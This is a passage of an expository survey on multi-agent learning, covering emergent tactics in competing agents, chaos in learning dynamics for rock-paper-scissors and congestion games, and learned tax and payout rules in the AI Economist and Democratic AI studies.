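*SPADE* (2026) reports a general form of this objection, the argument that learning systems plateau once they have exhausted the ways their environment can vary. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) shows that neither unlimited rewards nor an infinite choice of actions is enough to make a world open-ended; the agent must also be able to keep acquiring useful information about it. By this standard, making each game of hide-and-seek ten times longer would let the hiders earn more points but would not by itself give them anything new to learn.

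The experiment is therefore good evidence that competing agents can find much of what is possible in a world, including things its makers overlooked. It gives little reason to expect them to keep finding more if the world stays the same.

### Competing learners since 2025

Later agents have reached some of the same strategies far sooner because they began with knowledge that the 2019 agents had to discover. *AgentGarten* (2026) had a pretrained AI model play a version of hide-and-seek in which one hider and one seeker take turns instead of acting at the same time. The agents saw only computer-generated images of the arena and acted by writing short programs. After each round of five games, they reviewed what had gone wrong and wrote notes for the next round. Hiders were building shelters within 20 games (by round 4), and seekers were using ramps to cross walls within 50 (by round 10).

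*AgentGarten* warns against treating this as a direct comparison with 25 million and 100 million games. The model had already learned about walls and ramps from human writing and pictures, and its training data may even have included accounts of the OpenAI experiment, but it still had to learn how to carry out a plan. In one game, a seeker jumped from a ramp, fell short, moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again. Both milestones are also among the four that OpenAI's designers had found unsurprising, so the result is little evidence of whether such agents would discover something like box surfing.

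Competition has also produced unscripted tactics in physical machines. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained pairs of small drones in simulation and raced them in a real hall. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate before its opponent, 5 for passing it after, and 50 for completing a lap first, with small penalties for crashing and for abrupt turns. The drones learned to fly fast, overtake and block, although they received no reward for doing so. In one real race, the leading drone took a wide line into a gate and forced its rival into the frame.

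The usual method is to train a drone alone and reward it for getting closer to the next gate. This worked well on clear tracks, but drones trained this way never completed a run on tracks with obstacles, because they first had to fly away from the gate to get around the obstacle. Drones trained by competition won an average of 91 per cent of their simulated races against drones trained in other ways. Their speed also dropped less when they moved from simulation to the real hall. This suggests they did not depend on flaws in the simulated physics, although the researchers ran only a handful of real races.

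The agents still did badly against opponents they had not trained with. One of the other drones flew badly in the real hall and lost to everyone else, but the competition-trained drone crashed in all three races against it, twice while clearly ahead. Like the laser-tag agents, the competition-trained drone had probably overfitted to its training partner.

Dharna, Lu and Clune tried to make self-play produce more inventive strategies. They argue that ordinary self-play tends to settle on one good strategy and refine it, because only winning counts. They had language models write the programs for both sides of a chase game called Car Tag. The most successful version of their method kept a collection of different strategies and compared each new program only with the most similar one in the collection, so a promising but unusual program could be kept even if it lost to the current champion.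 Some of the programs beat strong strategies designed by people.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) studied a longer contest in Core War, a game in which programs share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. In each round, a language model revised programs until one could beat all the earlier winners. Keeping the old winners as opponents helps prevent the contest from cycling through the same strategies. A program developed against a single opponent could beat only about 28 per cent of a set of human-written programs, but the winners got better at beating a range of opponents as the rounds went on.

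When Kumar and colleagues repeated the process, the winners of the separate runs came to behave more alike. It was still hard to predict from their code how they would do in a battle, because a small change could reverse the result. The pattern of a long contest was therefore easier to predict than the course of a single battle.

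## Two learners playing rock-paper-scissors: chaos in the mathematical sense

Two agents with three actions each, in a world with no physics and no chance, can be as hard to forecast as programs that fight inside a computer's memory, where a small change in code can reverse a battle. *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) showed this with rock-paper-scissors. For some settings of the game, the players' learning is mathematically chaotic, so even tiny errors in the starting values make a long-term forecast useless.

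### The game and its ties

The players are X and Y. A win is worth 1 point and a loss −1. A tie is worth 0 in the ordinary game, but here each player has its own tie value, $\varepsilon_X$ or $\varepsilon_Y$, between −1 and 1. X's rewards are as follows, and Y's have the same form with $\varepsilon_Y$.

| | Y plays rock | Y plays paper | Y plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X plays rock** | $\varepsilon_X$ | −1 | 1 |
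| **X plays paper** | 1 | $\varepsilon_X$ | −1 |
| **X plays scissors** | −1 | 1 | $\varepsilon_X$ |

Sato and colleagues give the example of two broadcasters competing for the same time slot. The audience prefers sport to news, news to drama and drama to sport. If both show news, they tie, but the one with the better programme still wins some viewers from the other. If the audience has a fixed size, one broadcaster's gain is the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum and $\varepsilon_Y = -\varepsilon_X$.

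The only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time. Players that learn from their rewards may or may not reach it.

### From memories to replicator equations

Each player keeps a score $Q_i$ for each move $i$, based on the rewards that the move has brought. The scores are simpler than those in Q-learning, because there is only one situation and a move has no effect on later rounds. Sato and Crutchfield (2002), in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, let the players forget as well. A score then changes at the rate

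$$\dot Q_i = R_i - \alpha Q_i$$

where $R_i$ is the average reward for move $i$ against the opponent's current mix of moves, and $\alpha$ is the rate of forgetting. At $\alpha = 0$ the player has a perfect memory and gives old rewards as much weight as new ones.

The player turns its scores into probabilities:

$$x_i = \frac{e^{\beta Q_i}}{\sum_n e^{\beta Q_n}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the probability of playing move $i$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the scores affect the choice. At $\beta = 0$, the player ignores the scores and picks at random. At $\beta = 1$, a player with scores of 1, 0 and 0 picks the best move 58 per cent of the time and each of the others 21 per cent.

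Differentiating the second formula gives the growth rate of each probability, $\dot x_i / x_i = \beta(\dot Q_i - \sum_n x_n \dot Q_n)$. It remains to put in the first formula and to replace $\beta Q_i$ with $\ln x_i$, which differs from it only by an amount that is the same for every move and so cancels. The result is an equation in which the scores no longer appear:

$$\frac{\dot x_i}{x_i} = \beta\big[(A\mathbf y)_i - \mathbf x \cdot A\mathbf y\big] + \alpha\Big[\sum_n x_n \ln x_n - \ln x_i\Big]$$

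$A$ is X's table of rewards, and $\mathbf x$ and $\mathbf y$ are the two players' mixes of moves. The bracket after $\beta$ is what move $i$ earns against Y's mix, minus what X earns on average, so X increases its use of moves that do better than average. For example, if ties are worth nothing, X plays all three moves equally, and Y plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, then paper earns X 0.25, compared with an average of 0. With $\beta = 1$, X's use of paper then grows at a rate of 25 per cent per unit of time.

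The bracket after $\alpha$ is positive for moves that X rarely plays and negative for moves it plays often, so forgetting pulls X back towards choosing at random.

Y has an equation of the same form. If neither learner forgets, the two equations are the coupled replicator equations. Biologists use replicator equations to describe species whose share of a population grows when they do better than average. The equations are coupled because X's growth rates depend on Y's mix, and Y's growth rates depend on X's mix.

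### Measuring chaos

Suppose that two copies of the game start a tiny distance $\delta_0$ apart, for instance with X's probabilities differing by a millionth. In a chaotic system, the distance between them grows exponentially on average for as long as it remains small:

$$\delta(t) \approx \delta_0\, e^{\lambda t}$$

The number $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov exponent, the long-run value of $\frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{\delta(t)}{\delta_0}$ as the initial distance $\delta_0$ shrinks towards zero. A system has one exponent for each independent direction in which it can move, so this game has four. The largest determines how quickly forecasts fail. If it is positive, errors grow exponentially.

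Sato and colleagues computed the exponents for players with perfect memories in the zero-sum game. Y always began with half rock, a quarter paper and a quarter scissors. X began with half rock, a little paper and the rest scissors. These are the largest exponents:

| X's initial share of paper | Tie value 0 | Tie value 0.25 | Tie value 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 0 | 0.0490 | 0.0616 |
| 2% | about 0 | 0.0353 | 0.0350 |
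| 3% | about 0 | 0.0166 | 0.0281 |
| 4% | about 0 | about 0 | 0.0121 |
| 5% | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

When ties are worth nothing, both players' mixes of rock, paper and scissors move around the equilibrium for ever in a regular way. With a tie value of 0.5, play is chaotic if player X starts with 4 per cent paper and regular if X starts with 5 per cent. Sato and colleagues found regular and chaotic paths so finely interwoven that nobody can predict which kind will follow from an arbitrary starting point.

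None of these paths leads to the equilibrium. In a zero-sum game between players with perfect memories, a measure of their combined distance from the equilibrium stays constant, so one player can move closer only if the other moves away. Both players can be at the equilibrium only if they start there.

### The forecast horizon

Rearranging the formula for $\delta(t)$ gives the time until an initial error $\delta_0$ grows to the largest error $\Delta$ that the forecaster will tolerate:

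$$T \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

Suppose that someone knows the starting probabilities to within a millionth and wants a forecast that is right to within a tenth. At the highest exponent in the table, 0.0616, the forecast lasts for about $\ln(100{,}000)/0.0616 \approx 187$ units of time. (At $\beta = 1$, one unit is how long a move that earns a point more than average takes to become about 2.7 times as common, if its advantage lasts.)

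Measuring the starting probabilities a thousand times more precisely lengthens the forecast by only $\ln(1{,}000)/\lambda$, or about $6.9/\lambda$. Here that is 112 time units, which extends the forecast from 187 to 299. Making the original forecast last ten times as long would require knowing the starting probabilities to 51 decimal places. When play is regular, errors grow roughly in proportion to time, so the same thousandfold improvement makes the forecast last about a thousand times as long.

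Gagliano compared *Agence* to a double pendulum, which has the same property. Nobody could have forecast a chaotic run from approximate measurements, but a designer can replay it by reusing its exact starting values.

### What forgetting does

In the zero-sum game, the players reach the equilibrium if both forget, even slightly. Outcomes vary more in games that are not zero-sum. *Stability and Diversity in Collective Adaptation*, by Sato, Akiyama and Crutchfield, explores these games along with the earlier cases. The table combines results from all three papers.

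| Tie values (X, Y) | Forgetting rates (X, Y) | Long-run play |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, −0.5 | both above 0 | settles at the equilibrium |
| 0.5, −0.3 | above 0.055, 0.01 | settles at the equilibrium |
| 0.5, −0.3 | 0.025, 0.01 | repeats a cycle |
| 0.5, −0.3 | 0.0198, 0.01 | chaotic |
| 0.5, −0.365 | 0.01, 0.01 | chaotic |
| 0.5, 0.025 | 0.01, 0.01 | repeats a cycle |
| −0.1, 0.05 | 0, 0 | longer and longer spells on one move, in a regular order |
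| 0.1, −0.05 | 0, 0 | longer and longer spells on one move, irregularly |

When the learners forget, chaos can occur only if the two tie values add up to more than zero. Sato, Akiyama and Crutchfield trace the irregular play in the last row to the reward for ties. A player losing to paper would normally switch to scissors, but if ties bring a reward, it may switch to paper instead. The players then no longer follow a single closed cycle.

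A designer could therefore remove the chaos in the game with tie values of 0.5 and −0.3 by making X forget about three times as fast. The designer would also have to wait a long time to see the players' long-run behaviour, which took about 100 million units of time to appear in one chaotic case.

The same setup extends to three players. When all three forgot at a rate of 0.01, one set of tie values produced a repeating cycle and another produced chaos, with a largest Lyapunov exponent of 0.045. A second exponent was also positive, so errors grew in two directions at once.

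### Predictable averages

Even when play is chaotic, each player's long-run average mix of moves is easy to predict if the players have perfect memories and no move's probability approaches zero. Over a long time $T$, the average growth rate of $x_i$ is $[\ln x_i(T) - \ln x_i(0)]/T$, which tends to zero because the numerator stays bounded while $T$ grows. Each of X's moves therefore does as well, on average, as X's play overall. This requires Y to play each move a third of the time on average, because no other mix makes X's moves equally good. The same argument applies to X.

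The average rewards are predictable too. At the equilibrium, the players tie a third of the time and their wins and losses cancel out. With a tie value of 0.5, X therefore gains about 0.17 points per round on average and Y loses as much. Sato and colleagues report that every path in the zero-sum game has this same average, chaotic or not. Rewards vary more from step to step away from the equilibrium, so a player that dislikes risk would prefer the equilibrium.

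Sato and colleagues also conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either at the equilibrium or in chaos. They argue that if a player's learning follows a regular pattern, an opponent that can extrapolate the pattern will exploit it, whereas nobody can profit from a forecast at the equilibrium or in chaos. This seems too strong. Chaos rules out long forecasts, but it offers much less protection against short ones, and an opponent needs to forecast only the next few rounds to profit. At an exponent of 0.0616, a small error takes about 11 units of time to double.

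### Games with more moves and more players

Rock-paper-scissors with unequal ties is a special case, and researchers have since studied how common chaos is in games in general. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) drew the rewards for two-player games at random and let the players learn by a rule with similar forgetting and sensitivity parameters. *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017) reports that Galla and Farmer found cycles and chaos likely in games with many moves when players had long memories and what was good for one tended to be bad for the other. The chaos also involved many more independent directions than in rock-paper-scissors, which makes it look essentially random.

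Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2016) extended the approach beyond two players in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*. Later authors cite their simulations as evidence that chaos is typical in complicated games.

In many simple games, however, the learners do settle. Pangallo and colleagues classified all games with two players and two moves by following each player's best response to the other. In shove-or-yield and the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best responses soon stop at an equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if the coins match and the other if they differ, so one of them always wants to switch, and the best responses go round in a circle. Only games of this kind produced lasting cycles or chaos, and only when the players adapted quickly and forgot slowly.

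This suggests that a designer can check, before running anything, whether the agents' best responses reach a point where no agent has a reason to change tactics. If they do, learning will probably settle. If every successful tactic creates a reason to abandon it, the designer should expect learning to have trouble settling. The check is easy with two moves, but in a world like hide-and-seek nobody can list the tactics in advance.

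Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021) proved in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* that for essentially any system that changes smoothly over time, there is a game whose learners reproduce its behaviour. The proof uses the equations that ecologists use for competing species, and it needs only replicator learning and a fixed table of rewards. As an example, they built a game whose learners trace the Lorenz attractor, the butterfly-shaped path that made chaos in simplified weather models famous.

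The learners in that game also have no regret, meaning that in the long run each earns on average at least as much as it would have by sticking to any one move. Regret is a standard test of whether a learning method works, and these learners pass it even though their behaviour is chaotic. A designer who monitored only their rewards would have no reason to suspect the chaos.

Andrade and colleagues conclude that there is almost certainly no hope of a general understanding of how learners behave in games, because it would amount to a general understanding of everything that changes smoothly. But they designed their games for the proof, and the theorem does not show how often such games arise by chance. It also leaves open how much can be learned about a particular game.

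### Crowds that overshoot

Chaos can also arise among agents whose interests are much better aligned. In a congestion game, a large population chooses between two resources, such as roads, and each costs more to use the more people choose it. (Researchers have since put language-model agents in similar crowding games.) If a share $x$ of the agents take the first road today, a common learning rule called multiplicative weights gives tomorrow's share as

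$$x' = \frac{x}{x + (1-x)\,e^{a(x-b)}}$$

where $b$ is the share at which both roads cost the same, which is the equilibrium. The number $a$ increases with how fast the agents learn and with how many of them there are.

Suppose that $b$ is 30 per cent and that 40 per cent of drivers take the first road today. With $a = 5$, the share falls to 29 per cent tomorrow, close to the equilibrium. With $a = 20$, it falls to 8 per cent, jumps to 87 per cent the day after, and then drops to almost nothing. Each driver reacts sensibly to yesterday's traffic, but the share overshoots because they all react at once.

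Play always settles if $a$ is no more than $2/(b(1-b))$, which is about 9.5 in this example. For larger $a$, play can cycle, and for large enough $a$ it becomes chaotic unless the two roads are identical. Because $a$ depends on the number of drivers, adding more can destabilise a game even if each one learns as before.

Chaos can occur even when agents adjust how fast they learn, as Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues (2023) proved for large populations in *Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates*. Their agents choose between two roads, taking smaller learning steps when one road has clearly been better on average and larger ones when the two have been about equal. An earlier method of this kind, Win or Learn Fast, stabilises learning in all games with two players and two moves, but it requires each agent to know its own equilibrium strategy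 in advance, which the 2023 method does not.

The proof concerns Li–Yorke chaos, which is a different test from a positive Lyapunov exponent. It requires an uncountable set of starting points. The paths from any two of these points must come arbitrarily close together and move apart again, infinitely often. Such a set can exist even when nearly all other starting points lead to a simple repeating cycle. The theorem therefore shows that complicated paths are possible, but a typical run may still be easy to forecast.

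Real populations are also more varied than this, but differences between agents don't always smooth out the swings. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, let agents start with different beliefs and learn at different speeds. If $a$ is below 8 for every agent, play settles, although the starting beliefs determine how the agents divide up the roads. If the roads differ and all the agents learn fast enough, play is chaotic. In the setting of *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games* (2025), however, the differences between learners vanish and play converges to equilibrium.

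Even in the chaotic case, the average share of traffic on each road converges to its equilibrium value. Bielawski and colleagues illustrate this with two equally large groups, one of which learns three times as fast as the other. The first road's average share was 30 per cent, its equilibrium value. But one group used the road more than the other, and each group's average depended irregularly on the speed of learning. A single agent's average may never converge.

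Learners can also lose much more than they would at equilibrium, even when their average behaviour matches it. Suppose drivers choose between two identical roads, and each driver loses half a point if everyone takes the same road, and proportionally less if fewer do. At equilibrium, half the drivers take each road and everyone loses 0.25. Now suppose the first road carries 90 per cent of the drivers one day and 10 per cent the next, and keeps alternating. Its average share is still half, and its average loss across days is still 0.25. But each day 90 per cent of drivers are on the crowded road and lose 0.45, while the rest lose 0.05. The average loss per driver is therefore 0.41, which is 64 per cent more than at equilibrium. Bielawski and colleagues report in their published abstract that chaos makes society as a whole worse off.

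Forgetting is a more promising remedy here, as it was in rock-paper-scissors. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2023) found in *Memory loss can prevent chaos in games dynamics* that chaos can be prevented in the same kind of game if agents discount their past experience. But forgetting also pushes agents towards choosing at random. Pangallo and colleagues found that very forgetful players settle near an even mix of their moves, which may be far from the equilibrium. In the earlier road example, about half the drivers would then take a road that should carry 30 per cent of them.

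In the newest work, learning speed alone does not determine whether play becomes chaotic. Metaxas and Sapsis (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events*, added a rare disaster, such as a severe accident, to one of the roads. The agents share a belief about how likely the disaster is, which they update gradually according to how heavily people use the road. A stable equilibrium can then coexist with cycles and chaos, and the starting point determines which the population ends up in. When the agents learn very fast, play becomes a predictable cycle again. The average share of traffic still converges to the equilibrium.

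### From equations to neural networks

These proofs do not apply to the neural networks that gathered apples or played hide-and-seek. The replicator equations assume that each player goes through many rounds between adjustments, so that luck averages out, and that the table of rewards stays the same. Sato, Akiyama and Crutchfield warn that these assumptions fail for agents that adapt quickly. The equations also cover only a single situation, whereas the agents in Gathering faced a huge number.

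Much smaller departures from the equations can matter. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, compared three learning rules that update in separate steps, including multiplicative weights. All three turn into the replicator equations as the steps become very small. With steps of ordinary size, they can behave in drastically different ways, even in symmetric games with two players and two moves. A Lyapunov exponent computed for one rule is therefore a poor guide to how another rule behaves, and an even poorer guide to how a network with thousands of weights behaves.

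The negative results generalize better than the numbers. Replicator learning is a special case of a broad family of learning methods. No simple theory can cover replicator learning in the games of Andrade and colleagues, so none can cover the whole family. Noise does not necessarily remove chaos, since the results of Pangallo and colleagues held when they added chance to the learning. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues mention that adaptive learning rates have made PPO, the method behind the hide-and-seek agents, more stable in small games. Little is known about larger games, and Zheng and colleagues list deep reinforcement learning among the methods that need further study in games.

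Researchers could measure the exponent for neural networks directly. They would make two copies of a group of agents, change a single weight in one copy by a millionth, train both with identical random numbers, and record how quickly their behaviour diverged. The experiments with apples, the orchard and hide-and-seek did not include such a test, so differences between their runs could come from chaos or from the random numbers each run started with.

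## A simulated economy with a learned tax: shaping agents through rules

Two learners are enough to make rock-paper-scissors chaotic. A third learner that kept changing the rules while they played might make matters worse. Governments are roughly in the position of that third learner, because they change taxes in response to how people work, and people then adjust their work to the new taxes.

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) built a small simulated economy at the software company Salesforce. The journal version (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) added more worlds and longer training. Simulated workers learned to earn money while a planner, also a learning program, learned to tax them. The workers stayed selfish, unlike the agents in the orchard, which researchers made less selfish by changing their rewards. The planner could influence the workers only by changing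 how many coins they kept.

### Workers, houses and coins

In the basic version, four workers share a 25-by-25 grid, which water divides into four areas. Wood and stone appear at fixed places and grow back at random. A worker can use one unit of each to build a house, which earns between 11.3 and 22.2 coins depending on the worker's skill. Workers can also trade wood and stone in a market. They cannot walk through one another or each other's houses, so they can block rivals. A run lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years.

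A worker's reward at each step is the change in its utility:

$$u = \frac{C^{1-\eta} - 1}{1-\eta} - L$$

$C$ is the number of coins the agent has, and $L$ is the total effort it has put in so far. The constant $\eta$, set at 0.23 in the 2020 version, makes each extra coin worth less than the last. Building a house takes 2.1 points of effort, and moving or gathering takes 0.21 each time.

For the most skilled worker, the coins from a house are worth about 7.5 points if it already has 100 coins, but only 4.5 if it has 1,000. Suppose the worker with 1,000 coins must pay half of its coins from the house in tax. The planner shares all the revenue equally among the four workers, so the builder gets a quarter of its payment back and keeps 62.5 per cent of the coins. These are worth 2.8 points, or 0.7 after subtracting the effort of building. If gathering the wood and stone takes more than 0.7 points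 of effort, the worker does better to stop, so the tax can change its best action without changing its reward formula.

At the start of each tax year, the planner sets a rate for each of seven income brackets. Rates range from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 5 percentage points, so there are about 1.8 billion possible schedules. Every worker faces the same schedule. The planner can see how many coins and materials the workers have, but not their skill or effort.

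The planner's main objective was productivity times equality:

$$\text{welfare} = \Big(\sum_i C_i\Big)\Big(1 - \frac{N}{N-1}\,\text{Gini}\Big)$$

The orchard's equality formula multiplies the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, by $N/(N-1)$ and subtracts the result from 1, so that equality is exactly 0 when one of the $N$ workers owns everything. If four workers have 100, 200, 300 and 1,400 coins, equality is one third and welfare is about 667. A tax that reduced the total from 2,000 to 1,800 coins but raised equality to one half would increase welfare to 900.

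### Learning on two levels

Each simulated year, the planner sets the tax rates, the workers gather, trade and build, and the planner then collects the tax and shares it out. After a batch of this experience, training shifts the workers' neural network towards actions that brought more utility and the planner's network towards rates that brought more welfare. Both networks are trained with PPO, as the hide-and-seek agents were. The workers share one network, but they behave differently because each one observes its own skill and surroundings.

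The planner and the workers are hard to train together because each learns from behaviour that the other is about to change. Suppose the planner tries a tax rate of 80 per cent. The workers at first keep working as they did under low taxes, so equality jumps, output holds up and the planner learns that high rates are good. The workers then learn to work less, and output collapses. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of learned social and economic rules, compares this to two pedestrians who collide because both step the same way to avoid each other.

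Workers may also stop working before they have learned to earn anything. Nearly every action takes effort and few bring in coins, so an untrained worker that also faces high taxes can learn that doing nothing is best. If all the workers are idle, the planner can't learn which tax rates are better, because every rate raises nothing when incomes are zero.

Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the system in stages. For the first 50 million steps there were no taxes, and the penalty for effort rose gradually. The team then introduced taxes with a cap on the rates. In the 2020 version, this cap rose from 10 to 100 per cent over 54 million steps. A bonus for randomness kept the early rates erratic, so that the workers learned to respond to many different schedules before the planner began choosing among them. When the planner started choosing too soon, it failed to improve. Even so, welfare swung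 widely early in training.

Even so, a designer who had seen one run could roughly predict the tax schedule that another run with the same world and objective would produce. Zheng and colleagues compared schedules from repeated runs with different random numbers. The typical distance between two schedules was 0.15 if they came from the same world and objective, and 0.57 otherwise. Without seeing a run first, the designer would have found prediction much harder, and the team say they cannot intuitively explain the schedules even afterwards.

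### Against no tax, the US rates and the Saez formula

The researchers compared the planner with three alternatives: no tax at all, a version of the 2018 US federal income tax with rates from 10 to 37 per cent, and a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. The formula gives the best tax rate $\tau$ on an extra coin of income at each income level $z$:

$$\tau(z) = \frac{1-G(z)}{1-G(z)+a(z)\,e(z)}$$

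$G$ is how much the government values an extra coin for people earning more than $z$, compared with one for the average person. $a$ describes the shape of the income distribution. $e$ is the elasticity, the percentage by which income rises when people keep 1 per cent more of each extra coin. If $G = 0.4$ and $a = 2$, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a tax rate of 26 per cent, while an elasticity of 3 gives 9 per cent.

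As a check, the team first trained the planner in a much simpler economy that met the formula's assumptions, where 100 workers each made a single decision about how much to work. The learned schedule closely matched Saez's. In the world with wood and stone, the planner did better than the formula:

| Version | Workers | Measure of welfare | Gain over Saez |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4 | productivity × equality | 16% |
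| 2022 | 4 | productivity × equality | 12% |
| 2022 | 10 | productivity × equality | 8.6% |
| 2022 | 4 | utility, weighted towards the poor | 8% |
| 2022 | 10 | utility, weighted towards the poor | 2% |

Compared with no tax, the 2020 planner raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent. That works out to about 31 per cent more welfare by the planner's own measure.

The gains were probably smaller in 2022 partly because the formula used for comparison was better tuned. In 2020, the team estimated the formula's elasticity from the workers' past incomes and tax rates. In 2022, it tried many values and used the one that worked best. A standard estimate put the elasticity in the four-worker world at about 0.87, but the formula produced the most welfare with a value of about 3.

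This mismatch arises largely because the formula assumes that one worker's response to a tax does not affect other workers. When the planner raised the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, only the best builder earned enough to pay it. But that builder then bought less wood and stone, so prices fell and the two least skilled workers earned less too.

In the four-worker world, the planner set the highest tax rates on income between 39 and 160 coins and the lowest in the brackets on either side. By contrast, rates in the US schedule rise with income, and those in the Saez schedule for this world mostly fall.

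### Division of labour

The workers began with the same range of actions but settled into different jobs. The less skilled workers gathered wood and stone and sold them, while the most skilled bought materials and built houses. In one run from the 2020 version, the worker with the second-highest skill built several houses early on, then switched to gathering and selling.

Nobody assigned these roles, but the payoffs make them easy to predict. A worker that earns 11.3 coins per house can sell the materials for, say, 14 coins and avoid the effort of building. The best builder earns 22.2 coins from a house built with those materials, so it gains 8.2 coins without gathering anything. In the 2022 version, the map strengthened this incentive because the best builder started in the area with no wood or stone.

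Taxes affected how much the workers specialised. Under the Saez rates in the 2020 version, the gatherers collected less and the builder fetched more of its own materials, so it built less and paid the others fewer coins through trade. The learned tax therefore made incomes more equal partly by sustaining trade among the workers.

### Workers that timed their income

The most skilled workers also learned to pay less tax by alternating between years of high and low income instead of earning the same total at a steady rate. They could not hide income from the planner, so this was not tax evasion.

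A tax with two brackets shows why this works. Suppose the rate is 50 per cent on the first 100 coins a worker earns in a year and 20 per cent on anything above that, and the worker earns 300 coins over two years.

| Income in the two years | Tax in year 1 | Tax in year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 and 150 | 50 + 10 = 60 | 60 | 120 |
| 300 and 0 | 50 + 40 = 90 | 0 | 90 |

The worker saves 30 coins in tax by earning everything in one year, because its income passes through the high-tax bracket once instead of twice. The four workers share the tax revenue equally, so each receives 7.5 coins less. That leaves the worker 22.5 coins ahead and the other three 7.5 coins worse off each.

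If the two rates are swapped, bunching income raises the tax from 90 coins to 120. Accordingly, the simulated workers timed their income under the Saez and learned schedules, which both tax some higher brackets at lower rates, but not under the US schedule, whose rates only rise.

This was easy because wood and stone did not count as income until a worker sold them or built with them, so a worker could stockpile materials in one year and build in the next. Like box surfing in hide-and-seek, the tactic used a feature of the world in a way its designers had not scripted. Anyone with the tax schedule could have predicted the tactic using the arithmetic above, but the schedule did not exist until the planner had learned it. A designer could stop the tactic by taxing each worker's average income over several years.

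The planner lost more revenue as workers timed their income more, but it still collected more than any of the alternatives.

### The same taxes with human players

In the 2020 version, Zheng and colleagues also tested a learned schedule on people. They recruited players in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Groups of four played five-minute games under each of the four tax systems, in random order. Pay depended on a player's coins and effort, and averaged about $20 an hour.

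With human players, the learned tax schedule did about as well as the Saez and US rates on productivity times equality, and significantly better only than no tax. It beat all three on the measure that gives more weight to poorer players, though the planner had not mainly trained on that measure. The 16 per cent gain over Saez in simulation did not clearly carry over to people.

The game was also simplified. The team could not design a trading screen that players found usable, so it removed the market, and with it the trade that had led to the division of labour. Players faced one fixed tax schedule, which the team had picked from several successful ones, instead of a planner that responded each year. People produced less than the trained workers, so the researchers divided the bracket thresholds by three. They also left out 14 of the 125 games because total output was below 1,000 coins. Most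 of these probably had idle players or bad connections, but output was one of the two things the experiment measured, so if a tax discouraged work, this rule could have removed its worst games.

People also blocked each other's way to the wood and stone, and trapped each other in corners. The trained workers could have done the same but learned not to, since they could profit from trading with their neighbours. The people had no market, which may explain part of this difference. Zheng and colleagues suspect that people also find it intuitive to keep others away from a resource, as the agents in the walled orchard learned to do.

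### Objections to a learned tax

Economists have long warned that past data are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people change their behaviour in response. Zheng and colleagues say their method avoids this problem because the workers adapt to each tax as the planner tries it. But they adapt only in ways the simulation allows. They cannot emigrate, hide income or retrain for a better job, and any of these could change which tax is best. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same point, and adds that the ranking of the taxes also depends on how welfare is measured.

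In the experiment, which tax schedule did better often depended on the measure used. Saez's rates always beat the US schedule on utility weighted towards the poor, but the US schedule often did better on productivity times equality. Multiplying those two quantities is also a moral judgement. It implies, for instance, that losing 30 per cent of all income is worthwhile if equality rises by more than 43 per cent. Many people would reject that trade, and training cannot settle whether they are right.

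Tacchetti and colleagues doubt that voters would accept the result. They describe the original tax rates as above 50 per cent at all incomes and up to 80 per cent for lower earners, although the shared revenue still left the least skilled workers better off overall. The Salesforce team did not recommend its schedules for real use, and it again called the work a proof of concept in a follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021).

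### Rules trained on human behaviour

One response to these objections is to train the planner on human behaviour and let people judge the result. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, did this with an investment game. Four players each received coins and chose how many to put into a shared fund, which grew before a planner paid it out. One player could start with 10 coins and the other three with as few as 2. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted, then trained a planner to win the imitators' votes.

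The learned rule paid players according to the share of their own coins they contributed. If one player gives 5 coins out of 10 and another gives 2 out of 2, a rule based on amounts pays the first player two and a half times as much as the second, while a rule based on shares pays the second twice as much as the first. The learned rule also paid almost nothing to players who gave less than about half. Tacchetti and colleagues report that new human players preferred it to the researchers' own rules and to rules set by people acting as planner. However, a rule can win a majority by treating a minority badly.

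A later experiment, reported in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), was more like the orchard. In each round, a planner divided a pool of 200 units among four people. They could keep their share or return some of it, and whatever they returned grew by 40 per cent. If the planner gave everyone equal amounts, players kept too much and the pool usually ran out. If it gave each player an amount proportional to what they had returned, anyone who returned nothing got nothing in the next round, and so could never contribute again.

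A planner trained on imitators of human players found a better rule. It typically cut off people who returned nothing for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer to bring them back, and it shared more equally when the pool was full. Human players earned about 150 per cent more than under the best of the simple rules, and their earnings were more equal than under the proportional rule. At least one player was still playing at the end in 65 per cent of games, and all four were still playing in 55 per cent of those games. Under the proportional rule, at least one player lasted to the end almost as often, but all four never did.

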